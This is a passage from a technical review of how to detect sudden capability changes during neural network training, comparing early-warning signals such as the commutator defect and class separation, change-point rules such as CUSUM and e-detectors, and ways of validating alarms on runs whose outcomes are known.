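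Dropout may be more useful for comparing checkpoints after the transition. Around epoch 1,000, even a little dropout hurt test accuracy. By about epoch 1,500, the network could lose up to a fifth of its neurons with little effect.

### The loss-landscape defect

The commutator defect measures how much the order of two training steps matters. To compute it, a program copies the current weights and picks two batches of training examples, A and B. It updates one copy on A and then B, and the other on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps as measured from the starting weights:

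D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights, η is the test's learning rate, and g_A and g_B are the gradients, which give the direction in which the loss on each batch rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient on batch A is always 2, and the gradient on batch B equals the weight. Updating on A first moves the weight to 0.8 and then 0.72. Updating on B first moves it to 0.9 and then 0.7. The final weights differ by 0.02. Dividing this difference by the product of the two steps measured from the starting weight (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02) gives D = 1. If the gradient on B started at the same value but changed ten times as fast, D would be 10. A high defect means the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights move.

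In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) raised an alarm when the median of five such measurements exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. The method needs no test data, but each measurement takes four passes like the one in a training step, so taking five every 100 steps would add about 20 percent to the compute used in training.

One of Xu's tasks was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Twelve of 13 runs generalized. In 11 of them the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before generalization, and in the twelfth there was no alarm. In the other task, networks tracked how deeply brackets were nested, and the lead ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps. Xu's earlier study, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), found leads of 600 to 1,600 steps in 12 runs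 on modular arithmetic.

These leads depend heavily on which point in training counts as the change. At one learning rate on the bracket task, the alarm came an average of about 4,700 steps before accuracy had stayed at 98 percent or more for three checks, but only 800 steps before accuracy first reached 95 percent. The alarm came at step 200 in all three of those runs, although they reached 95 percent at steps 600, 1,000 and 1,400, so its timing did not help predict which run would generalize first.

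Xu also fitted a formula for the lead on SCAN, 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network generalizes. Nobody knows T when the alarm comes, so the formula can't be applied directly. It also gives an impossible result for the slowest run, which generalized at step 115,000. The predicted lead is about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

The runs that did not generalize are a more serious problem. In the modular arithmetic study, networks learning two of the six operations never passed 78 percent test accuracy, yet their defects still grew to 30 to 50 times the early value, well past the alarm rule's tenfold condition. Defects in the successful runs eventually grew at least 513-fold, but early on the two groups overlapped. The later paper reports "0 false positives" in six control runs, but this means that none of the controls generalized, not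 that none would have raised an alarm.

### Class separation

Golwala's own proposal, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), measures how clearly a network separates the possible answers internally. In arithmetic modulo 97 there are 97 answers, or classes. A program runs held-out examples through the network and records the activity of its second-to-last layer, treating each example as a point in space. It then averages the points in each class to find the class's center:

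ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centers) / (mean squared distance from examples to their own center)

If two centers are 2 units apart and every example is 2 units from its own center, the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If the centers move to 3 units apart and every example moves to 1.5 units from its own center, the ratio rises to 9/2.25 = 4. Golwala raised an alarm when the ratio exceeded 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

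In the eight runs on multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95 percent, with an average lead of 950 steps. In single runs on division and on combining permutations, it came 2,900 and 14,800 steps before. When the network trained on half of the multiplication table, there was no lead. With 40 percent of the table, the alarm came 500 steps late because the network reached 95 percent accuracy at step 3,000, when the program took its baseline.

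ILDR needs labeled test data and is slow to compute for such small networks. One measurement took as much time as 25 to 41 training steps, depending on which of Golwala's timings one uses.

Much of the alarm's lead may also come from measuring it to the point where test accuracy reaches 95 percent. In five further runs, Golwala checked test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was 7 percent in one run, 32 to 37 percent in three, and 99 percent in the other. Guessing would give about 1 percent, so a simple alarm based on test accuracy might have come almost as early.

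Golwala did not test ILDR on undisturbed runs that failed to generalize. When the learning rate was cut tenfold at the alarm, two of three networks had not generalized by step 20,000, so the alarm doesn't guarantee that a network will generalize if the training recipe changes afterward. ILDR also may not give advance warning on other kinds of data. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that, on image tasks, related measures of internal geometry changed at the same time as test performance.

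### Why correlation is not enough

A signal can correlate almost perfectly with a change and still give no warning. Mehendale and Chopra tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. In 29 transformers that generalized between steps 6,500 and 21,000, the timing of the steepest fall in rank correlated with the timing of generalization at 0.99. But the fall came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent.

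Howe found a similar problem with the training loss. The step at which the loss passed a well-chosen threshold ranked the 30 language models by when they learned to copy, with a correlation of 0.977. An internal measurement had the same correlation, but its typical lead was 975 steps. The typical lead for the loss was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Anyone proposing an early sign should therefore report its lead time along with its correlation.

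Other signals rise whether or not a change is coming. Networks that generalize on modular addition use repeating waves, and Mehendale and Chopra found that a measure of how wavelike the weights are rose before nearly every transition. It also triggered an alarm in all seven transformers that failed to generalize within 25,000 steps. Six of those had weaker weight decay than the rest and might have generalized later. But the alarm also went off in five simpler networks trained on shuffled answers, which had no rule to learn, so the measure was tracking training progress in general.

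A signal can also fail when the training recipe changes. In Howe's experiments on handwritten digits, a forecast based on the weight norm gave useful warning in ordinary runs. Howe then tested it on runs in which an intervention held the norm at a level where ordinary networks never generalized. These networks generalized anyway, and the forecast's typical lead time fell to zero. Another measure, which needed no labels, seemed to give very long warnings but was mainly detecting the intervention.

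### Choosing two measurements

A sensible minimum is one direct measure of the behavior of concern and one internal measure with a known reason to change before the behavior does. The table compares the main candidates.

| Measure | Cost of one check | Labeled test data? | Timing relative to held-out accuracy | Tested on runs without the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded held-out score | One pass over the test set | Yes | Often earlier | Yes, in one study |
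| Weight norm | A tenth of a training step | No | Before or after, depending on the task and threshold | Yes, in some studies |
| Loss oscillations | Almost nothing | No | Earlier, but gives no date | Yes, but with different settings |
| Dropout variance | 100 passes over the test set | Yes | About the same time | No |
| Commutator defect | About 20 training steps | No | Usually earlier | Yes, and it rose there too |
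| ILDR | 25 to 41 training steps | Yes | Usually earlier | No undisturbed runs |

The direct measure should test the behavior that would change the team's decision. If the team worries that a model will help with dangerous requests in unfamiliar wording, it should test such requests, since the model's answers to them could change while a general accuracy score stays flat. Recording both a pass-or-fail result and a graded score takes little extra work, because both come from the same answers. The team needs this measure even if it has a good internal signal. In Prakash and Martin's digit network, the late collapse did not show up in the weight norm or in several other internal measures.

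For the internal measure, a known reason is an explanation of how the network produces the behavior and why some part of that process has to come first. Howe's measurement qualifies because it tracks a component of the copying mechanism. The speed at which the norm falls also qualifies in a small network with strong weight decay and a long period of memorization, because blocking the fall prevented generalization. The defect has some support of this kind too. Xu delayed or prevented generalization by suppressing the weight changes associated with the defect, although artificially raising the defect did not speed up generalization on modular arithmetic.

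For most behaviors that worry developers of large models, nobody has yet identified such a component. Neither the pathway measures in OLMoE nor the turn in the weights during fine-tuning on risky advice has proved to be an early sign. Without one, a team would do better to spend its budget on more frequent direct tests of the behavior, with enough repeated answers to detect a small shift, than on an internal signal chosen because it worked for modular addition.

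## Setting the alarm rule

A model's test score moves a little from checkpoint to checkpoint even when its behavior hasn't changed. So before the run, a team needs to choose a rule for how large or persistent a rise must be to count as an alarm. Statisticians have worked on such rules since Walter Shewhart's control charts for factories in 1931, and they have found the best possible rule for the simplest version of the problem. Its guarantees depend on assumptions that training usually violates, and some violations can raise the false alarm rate from one in thousands of evaluations to about one in a hundred.

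### False alarms and delay

In the standard problem, measurements arrive one at a time. They are independent draws from one distribution, f₀, before the change point and from another, f₁, afterward. An alarm rule is a "stopping time", meaning that the decision to stop after the tenth measurement can depend only on the first ten.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of measurements before an alarm when nothing ever changes. Delay is harder to put into one number, because it depends on when the change comes and on the measurements before it. Statisticians use three main criteria:

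- **Lorden (1971)** takes the average delay in the worst case, over every possible change point and every possible set of earlier measurements.
- **Pollak (1985)** also takes the worst change point, but averages over the earlier measurements, counting only the cases with no false alarm so far.
- **Shiryaev (1963)** starts from a probability for each possible change point and minimizes the average delay, subject to a cap on the probability of a false alarm.

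Lorden's criterion is the most pessimistic. According to *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), it corresponds to knowing nothing about the change point, which may even depend on the measurements so far. Such dependence is a reasonable worry in training, because the same weights produce both the measurements and the change.

Shiryaev's approach suits a team that has some idea of when to expect a change. Suppose the team gives each new evaluation a 1 percent chance of being the first after the change, and currently thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the change has happened. Before the next score arrives, that probability rises to 10.9 percent. If the score is 2.5 times as likely after a change as before one, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 23 percent. The team raises an alarm when the probability passes a fixed level.

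### How CUSUM adds up evidence

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. It measures the evidence in a score x by the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

This is positive if the score is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. On average it is negative before the change and positive afterward. A running total of ℓ therefore tends to fall until the change point and rise from then on, so its lowest value is a good guess at when the change happened. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total has climbed far enough above its lowest value so far. Xie and colleagues give an equivalent form that needs only one stored number:

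W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ℓ(x))

Take a 400-item test on which the model scores 50 percent. If the items are independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise to 52.5 percent, which is one standard error. For normally distributed scores with the same spread before and after the change, the log-likelihood ratio is the shift divided by the variance, times the distance of the score from the midpoint between the two averages:

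ℓ(x) = (2.5 / 2.5²) × (x − 51.25) = 0.4 × (x − 51.25)

Scores above 51.25 percent add to the sum and scores below it subtract from it.

| Evaluation | Accuracy (%) | Evidence, ℓ | CUSUM, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 53.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 51.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 52.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Without the reset at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

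In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, meaning that no rule with at least the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes independent measurements and known distributions before and after the change. The best achievable delay under Pollak's criterion took longer to work out. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterizes it at any finite average run length and shows how to build rules that come as close to it as desired. Those rules may need weights and thresholds that vary over time. CUSUM is close to the best under Pollak's criterion when false alarms are rare, so a team unsure of its distributions has more to gain from checking them than from adopting the newer rules.

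### Why longer run lengths cost so little delay

After the change, each measurement adds an average of D in evidence to W, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f₀ to f₁. W therefore takes about b / D measurements to reach a threshold b.

The threshold also determines the false-alarm rate. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ averages exactly 1. Multiply these ratios together from any chosen starting point, and the product has at most a 1 in B chance of ever reaching B. Each measurement provides one new starting point, so it takes on the order of B measurements before one of the products gets there by luck. A more careful version of the argument shows that the average run length is at least B. CUSUM works with logarithms, so its threshold is ln B:

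average delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Xie and colleagues report that no rule can achieve a shorter delay than this when false alarms are very rare. The delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them ten times rarer adds only 2.3 / D measurements.

For normally distributed scores, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard errors. In the 400-item example the shift is one standard error, so D = 0.5. A threshold of ln 1,000 = 6.9 then gives a delay of about 14 evaluations, or 5,500 answered items. With 1,600 items per test, the standard error halves to 1.25 points, so the same shift is two standard errors and D rises to 2. The delay falls to about 3.5 evaluations, but that is still about 5,500 items. Changing the size of each test therefore has almost no effect on the total number of items needed. A team that wants to use fewer items has to look for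 a larger shift or accept more false alarms.

These delays are averages. With 400 items, the standard deviation of the delay is about seven evaluations, so an alarm after 7 evaluations or after 25 would be normal. For the small shift that Xie and colleagues illustrate, the same formula gives a delay of 400 measurements. The formula overestimates the delay at such a low threshold, but the delay of 60 in their example was still shorter than average by luck.

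The run-length guarantee is also only a minimum. For the 400-item test with a threshold of 6.9, a standard approximation gives a true average run length of about 6,000 evaluations. Lowering the threshold to about 5.1 would reduce the run length to 1,000 and the delay to ten or eleven evaluations. A team can do this only if it knows the pre-change score distribution well enough to simulate it.

Forecasting the change point in advance shortens the delay surprisingly little. Xie and colleagues give a version of the delay formula for Shiryaev's criterion. With the probability of a false alarm capped at 1 in 1,000, a prior that gives each evaluation a 1 percent chance of being the change point shortens the delay in the example from 13.8 evaluations to 13.5. A 10 percent chance shortens it to 11.4. Forecasts that are accurate only to within a factor of two are usually closer to the 1 percent case.

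### Related rules

Several other rules are as easy to run as CUSUM.

| Rule | What it compares with the threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | The latest score alone | Slow to detect small shifts |
| EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) | An average that gives recent scores more weight | The best weighting depends on the size of the shift |
| Page–Hinkley | The running total of each score's distance from the average so far, less a small allowance, measured from its lowest point | The average absorbs slow changes |
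| Shiryaev–Roberts | Evidence summed over all possible change points | Needs both distributions, as CUSUM does |

Comparing CUSUM with the Shewhart chart shows how much CUSUM gains from using earlier scores. For an average run length of 1,000 on the 400-item test, the chart's alarm level would be 57.7 percent. After a rise to 52.5 percent, only about one score in 55 would exceed that level, so the average delay would be about 55 evaluations. After a jump to 60 percent, though, the chart would usually raise an alarm at the first evaluation, while CUSUM tuned to a 2.5-point shift would usually need two.

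EWMA updates its average by Z(new) = λx + (1 − λ)Z(old), where x is the latest score. With λ = 0.2, the latest score counts for 20 percent of the average, the one before it for 16 percent and the one before that for 12.8 percent. The noise in the average settles at a third of the noise in a single score, or about 0.8 points for the 400-item test. The team doesn't have to specify what the scores will look like after the change, but it needs to know how they vary beforehand to set the threshold.

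The Shiryaev–Roberts rule updates its statistic by R(new) = (1 + R(old)) × f₁(x)/f₀(x). It adds up the evidence for every possible change point, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one. The rule's detection delay is also close to the best possible when false alarms are rare.

None of these rules can make up for a poor measurement. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tried three of them on real training runs, and the best pairing of rule and signal raised a timely alarm in only 9 of 26 declines.

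### A training run happens only once

The average run length is an average over many hypothetical runs, but a team usually has one run and wants to know how likely a false alarm is in it. For CUSUM with independent scores, the time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed. If the average run length is 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within 200 evaluations is 1 − e^(−200/1,000), or about 18 percent. A team that runs ten independent monitors at this setting, such as one for each dangerous skill, has an 86 percent chance of at least one false alarm over those 200 evaluations.

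An average run length of 1,000 does not by itself guarantee even the 18 percent. A rule that raised an alarm at the first evaluation half the time, and otherwise at evaluation 1,999, would also have that average. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a broad family of rules, including CUSUM, avoids this problem. If the threshold guarantees an average run length of B, the chance of a false alarm by evaluation t is at most t / B, because each of the t starting points has at most a 1 in B chance of producing one.

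With that bound, a team can choose B from the risk it will accept. To keep the chance of a false alarm in 200 evaluations below 5 percent, it needs B = 200 / 0.05 = 4,000. This raises the threshold from 6.9 to 8.3 and the delay in the 400-item example from 14 evaluations to 17. To keep the total risk from ten monitors below 5 percent, the team can allow each monitor 0.5 percent, which requires B = 40,000 and raises the delay to about 21 evaluations. The 5 percent limit holds even if the monitors tend to raise false alarms together. Reducing the risk from 86 percent to 5 percent is worth seven extra evaluations of delay.

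Products such as Composer keep training after release, so their evaluations have no set end. A team can still cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm by giving later starting points less and less weight. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of the time until the change. In the 400-item example, a change that comes ten times later takes roughly five more evaluations to detect. A company that can investigate occasional false alarms would usually do better to accept them than to use this cap.

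### Slow drift and gradual change

These figures assume that the average score stays constant until the change, but in training it often rises slowly. Suppose accuracy on the 400-item test starts at 50 percent and rises by 0.02 percentage points per evaluation through ordinary improvement. After 63 evaluations it passes the midpoint of 51.25 percent, and from then on the CUSUM total grows on average. An alarm is very likely by around evaluation 100, even though there has been no sudden change.

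A gradual change that the team wants to detect differs from normal improvement only in its speed. If accuracy rises by 0.1 points per evaluation, CUSUM raises its alarm after about 31 evaluations, when accuracy is already near 53 percent. The team therefore has to decide in advance what rate of improvement it regards as normal.

One remedy is to predict each score from earlier runs or from the scores so far, and apply CUSUM to the difference between prediction and result. Xie and colleagues describe a general version in which the likelihood of each score depends on all the scores before it. A prediction from earlier runs works only if the new run resembles them. A prediction from recent scores will rise along with a gradual increase and hide it from CUSUM.

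The other remedy is to set a ceiling on normal performance. If the team treats accuracy up to 51 percent as normal, drift below that level causes no false alarms, but a later rise to 52.5 percent is only 1.5 points above the ceiling. The information per evaluation falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the detection delay grows from 14 evaluations to about 38.

### Reusing the same test items

Developers usually give every checkpoint the same test, which makes scores easier to compare but undermines the standard-error calculation. The 2.5-point standard error mostly reflects which 400 items happened to be in the test, and reusing those items carries the same error into every checkpoint's score.

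Suppose the model's true accuracy on the whole pool of possible questions is 50 percent. The 400 chosen items have about a one in six chance of being easy enough to raise its score to 52.5 percent or more. If they are that easy and the team measured its 50 percent baseline on different questions, CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about 14 evaluations. The team can avoid this by measuring the baseline on the same items, but the scores still won't be independent, because neighboring checkpoints have similar weights and tend to get the same items right and wrong.

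Correlation between the noise in successive scores reduces the information each evaluation provides. If the noise in scores k evaluations apart has correlation r^k, this multiplies the information per evaluation by (1 − r) / (1 + r). With r = 0.5 and the same overall spread, the multiplier is one third, and a CUSUM adjusted for the correlation needs about 41 evaluations instead of 14 to detect the same change. If the team ignores the correlation and keeps the old threshold, a rough calculation puts the average run length before a false alarm at around a hundred evaluations, down from about 6,000. Testing more often doesn't solve the problem, because checkpoints that are closer together are usually more alike.

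Drawing fresh items at random for every evaluation removes the error the checkpoints share. This needs a large pool of questions, or a program that generates them, and it loses the precision of comparing two checkpoints on identical items. A team can recover some of that precision by also giving each new set to one frozen checkpoint and monitoring the difference in scores. If a set is unusually easy, both scores tend to rise, so the difference changes less. Testing the frozen checkpoint as well requires up to twice as many answers.

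*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) uses a frozen checkpoint to detect when the data arriving at a model have changed. The method scores all the new data with one saved copy of the model. Because the copy doesn't change, its scores stay independent as long as the data come from the same source. When monitoring training, the questions come from a fixed source and the model changes. The method can't detect that change because it scores with a frozen copy, but it could show that a new batch of test questions differs from the old ones.

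### Changes of unknown size

CUSUM needs a target shift, and a target that is too large can leave it almost unable to detect smaller shifts. In the 400-item example, a true rise of one point brings the average score to 51 percent, which is still below the midpoint. The sum therefore keeps falling on average after the change, and only a chance run of high scores will trigger an alarm. CUSUM still detects shifts larger than the target quickly. A ten-point rise adds 3.5 to the sum at each evaluation and takes about two evaluations to detect. The team should therefore set the target at the smallest shift that would affect its decision.

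If that shift is hard to name, the team can use the generalized likelihood ratio, which is calculated using whichever possible shift best fits the scores. The calculation usually gets longer with each new score, so in practice people limit it to a recent window. Titsias and colleagues estimate the average and spread before and after a possible change within such a window. With their default settings and a window of 40 measurements, the method can't run its first test until the window is full, and it then detects a change 10 to 30 measurements after it occurs. The method also divides a fixed false-alarm budget among successive tests. They make each test's share 1 percent smaller than the previous one's, so the first test gets only 1 percent of the total.

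It is often simpler to use a mixture, in which the team runs several monitors, each tuned to a different shift, and averages their likelihood-ratio statistics before taking the logarithm. With five monitors and a threshold of 1,000, an alarm is certain once the best-tuned monitor's statistic reaches 5,000. Compared with running that monitor alone, averaging raises the threshold it must reach by at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, which adds at most about three evaluations for the 2.5-point shift. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of monitors a mixture needs depends on the threshold and on how far apart the possible distributions before and after the change are.

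### Guarantees without a known distribution

E-detectors keep the run-length guarantee without a complete model of the scores. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a running statistic M that is never negative. As long as nothing has changed, the average value of M at any stopping time is at most the average number of measurements up to that time. If the alarm is set to go off when M reaches 1,000, then M averages at least 1,000 at the alarm, so the average number of measurements up to the alarm must be at least 1,000 when nothing has changed.

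A team can build an e-detector as a series of bets that the model has improved. Suppose "no change" means that accuracy is at most 50 percent. The team multiplies its stake by 1.05 for each right answer and by 0.95 for each wrong one. If the chance of a right answer is no more than 50 percent, the stake can't grow on average. On a 400-item test with 200 right answers, the stake shrinks to 0.61 of its value. With 210 right answers, or 52.5 percent, it grows to 1.65 times its value. Before each evaluation the team adds one new unit to the stake, in case the change is just about to happen:

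M(new) = (M(old) + 1) × (multiplier for this evaluation)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with the bet in place of the likelihood ratio. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, the same information per evaluation as before, so the delay is still about 14 evaluations. The extra protection adds no delay here because the team bets on each item separately. If the team used only the fact that a test score lies between 0 and 100 percent, the largest safe bet would gain about 0.05 per evaluation and the delay would be about 145 evaluations.

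The guarantee also allows baseline accuracy to vary in any way, as long as it stays at or below 50 percent and each item is a fresh random draw. E-detectors don't require independent measurements, but before the change, the chance of a right answer must stay at or below 50 percent given all the earlier results. Reusing the same items breaks this condition, because a high score on one test makes a high score on the next likely, so the guarantee no longer applies.

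Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points. They counted an average margin of −1 or worse as "no change" and wanted to detect an average better than 1. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average run length of more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They didn't have to model how the margins varied within or between seasons.

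CUSUM also has an e-detector version, but Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the baseline is unknown or shifting. In that case, both versions need the same threshold, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is always at least as large as the CUSUM statistic, so its alarm never comes later.

More recent methods don't need a ceiling on the baseline. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes one that runs a separate statistic for every possible baseline and raises an alarm only when all of them have passed the threshold. This method can detect a rise or a fall without knowing the level before or after. But the change has to come late enough for the earlier scores to establish a baseline, because a change at the very start looks the same as no change.

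*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) makes almost no assumptions about the shape of the two distributions. It finds that the delay of standard methods of this kind can grow with the square root of the average run length, while the new methods restore logarithmic growth. If a team raised the average run length from 1,000 to 100,000, a square-root delay would grow tenfold and a logarithmic one by two thirds.

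In their basic form, both methods assume that scores are independent and come from one fixed distribution until the change, so steady improvement counts as a change. Given enough evaluations, they will raise an alarm on almost any run in which the model is still learning. For a capability that improves steadily, an e-detector with a ceiling is usually better, because the team can set the ceiling at the level where it would start to worry.

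### The sequential test in the norm-separation paper

Truong and colleagues pair their law for forecasting the delay before generalization with a sequential test for confirming that a network has generalized. At each step, the test subtracts the network's held-out loss after generalization from its current held-out loss. It adds up these differences and stops when the total reaches ln(p / δ), where p is the modulus and δ is a chosen error probability.

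Anyone running this test needs to know, before the model generalizes, what its loss will be afterward. This is a minor problem on modular arithmetic, where the loss falls close to zero, but on most tasks the final loss isn't known in advance.

A more serious problem is that the test accumulates evidence before the network generalizes and almost none afterward. The proof assumes that the difference stays above some positive amount on average. That is true while the network still relies on memorized answers and its held-out loss is high. Once it has generalized, the difference is close to zero and the total stops growing.

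Based on the paper's measurements, the test would stop long before the networks generalized. For modulus 97 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is ln 1,940, or about 7.6. According to the line Truong and colleagues fitted to their data, the difference in loss before generalization is about 3 at each step. A running total started at memorization would therefore pass the threshold in three steps, whereas the networks took about 1,000 steps to generalize. A network that never generalized would set off the test just as quickly, and one that had already generalized might never set it off.

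The test's total doesn't show when the change happens. It grows quickly simply because the later network predicts the held-out answers better than the present one from the start. The test looks plausible because the difference between the two networks' held-out losses is an average log-likelihood ratio, the same kind of quantity that CUSUM adds up.

This error has little effect on the delay law. In the theory, the total delay is the time the weights take to shrink plus the time this test takes to stop. The second part is only a few steps in these experiments, and the forecasting procedure leaves it out.

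A working version would reverse the sign and add a reset, which makes it CUSUM applied to a falling loss. Suppose the held-out loss is about 3 after memorization and the team expects it to fall to nearly 0. At each evaluation, the monitor subtracts the current loss from the midpoint, 1.5, scales the difference to the noise in the measurements, and adds it to a running sum. The sum resets to zero whenever it would be negative, so it stays at zero while the loss is near 3 and starts to grow only when the loss drops below 1.5. The team still has to guess the final loss, but a rough guess is enough because it only sets the midpoint. If the held-out loss rises during memorization, as it did in the original division experiment, the sum stays at zero for longer.

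## Testing a monitor before relying on it

A threshold calculated from theory depends on assumptions about how scores vary, and training violates several of them. A team can find out how much this matters by trying its monitor on training runs whose outcomes it already knows and counting the mistakes. Three studies from 2026 did this with small networks. In one, an alarm rule with an excellent ranking score gave false alarms in half the runs that never changed. In another, a rule with no previous errors failed in every run of a test designed to break it. In the third, standard alarm rules missed about two thirds of the changes.

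### What to count

A test run that contains the change counts as a catch if the monitor raises an alarm early enough to be useful, and as a miss otherwise, even if an alarm comes later. In a run without the change, any alarm is false. These outcomes are counted per run, whereas the average run length is counted in measurements, so test runs should last about as long as the real run and include about as many evaluations. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 50 evaluations may still raise one in 500.

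The team also has to define what counts as the change. Howe first dated each change to when a score reached half of that run's own maximum. This definition failed twice, because one unusually high score late in a run raises the halfway mark and so moves the date of a change that happened much earlier. Howe then switched to a fixed threshold. In the language-model experiments, Howe counts a model as having learned to copy once its copying score reaches 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations, so that a single lucky score doesn't count. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 2 nats correspond to a factor of about 7.4 in probability.)

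### Runs in which the change never happens

All eight of Golwala's main runs generalized, between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm based on class separation went off an average of 950 steps earlier. A timer set to go off at step 3,800 in every run would also have caught all eight changes, with an average lead of 1,300 steps. The timer's setting was chosen with hindsight, and its lead varies more from run to run than the alarm's, so class separation gives some information about timing. But a team can't tell a good detector from an alarm that always goes off without negative runs, in which the change never happens.

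Leaving out the runs that didn't fail can also make a useless signal look good. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so any collapse was due to chance. Of 1,000 populations, 266 collapsed. The researchers checked the period just before each collapse for rising variance and rising autocorrelation (similarity between successive values), which ecologists use as signs of an approaching tipping point. Both were more common there than in the populations as a whole, because a streak of bad luck long enough to end in collapse looks like a trend just before the end. A team that searches only its failed runs for a warning signal can make the same mistake. It can avoid this by repeating the experiment and keeping every outcome.

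There are several ways to make negative runs. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) includes 15 runs on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. Xu switched off weight decay, but a network trained that way may generalize later. Howe calls such runs "budget-censored" and separates them from runs in which the ability cannot form, since an alarm in a budget-censored run may turn out to be right. For language models, Howe made negative runs by removing whatever the ability depends on from either the data or the network.

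### A high ranking score and a poor alarm

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested their monitor on transformers learning addition modulo 97. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability that the network gave to the right answer on each of the same 100 training examples. They summarized these 100 values with 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For each stretch of training, usually 500 steps, they then fitted a linear rule that predicts the quantiles' next movement from their last one. The residual is the size of the rule's error relative to that of the quantiles. A small residual means that the outputs are changing in a simple, regular way, and the researchers expected the residual to jump when the network began to reorganize.

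The alarm went off when the residual exceeded ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Both thresholds were chosen by rule of thumb and tested on 17 new runs. Five of these runs generalized late, and the other 12 had not generalized when training stopped at step 6,000.

The method's AUROC for these runs was 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen run with the change scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The method put about 56 of the 5 × 12 = 60 such pairs in the right order, but the alarms performed much worse.

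| Alarm rule | Changes caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 12) | Median lead of timely alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| Residual above 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
| Residual above 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | Not reported |

With the chosen rule, the monitor caught 80 percent of the changes and raised false alarms in 50 percent of the other runs. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. The exact 95 percent intervals are 28 to 99.5 percent for changes caught and 21 to 79 percent for false alarms. The median lead was 1,068 steps, with an interval of 142 to 2,426, but this leaves out the fifth generalizing run, in which the alarm came after the change. Including that run lowers the median to 574 steps. Calculating the lead only from timely alarms excludes negative values, which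 makes a monitor look somewhat better than it is.

A monitor that catches 80 percent of late changes but also flags half of the unchanged runs will raise mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose a late change happens in one run out of ten. In 100 runs, the monitor would catch eight of the ten changes and raise 45 false alarms in the other 90 runs, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be right.

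The same rule then raised no alarms on runs from four other random seeds, missing all five changes in those runs. Wang and colleagues report this and don't claim to have calibrated the threshold.

A ranking score can hide this kind of failure. In a hypothetical example, a team has three batches of six runs and sets its alarm at a score of 10.

| Batch | Scores with the change | Scores without it | AUROC | Result at a threshold of 10 |
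|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 15, 20 | 3, 5, 8 | 1.0 | 3 caught, no false alarms |
| B | 4, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | None caught |
| C | 22, 25, 30 | 12, 15, 18 | 1.0 | 3 caught, 3 false alarms |

AUROC is perfect in every batch because it depends only on the order of the scores within a batch. But an alarm has to use one threshold for all batches, because during a real run the team has a single score and no other runs from the same batch to compare it with.

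A ranking can also use information that comes too late for an alarm. If Wang and colleagues had ranked the runs by exactly what their alarm used, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that some threshold caught all five changes with at most four false alarms, barring ties. The rule that caught all five raised 11 false alarms, so they must have scored the runs differently for the ranking. The choice of score matters, because ranking a similar set of 22 runs by each run's highest residual gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The largest residuals came from networks without weight decay, which did not generalize in time.

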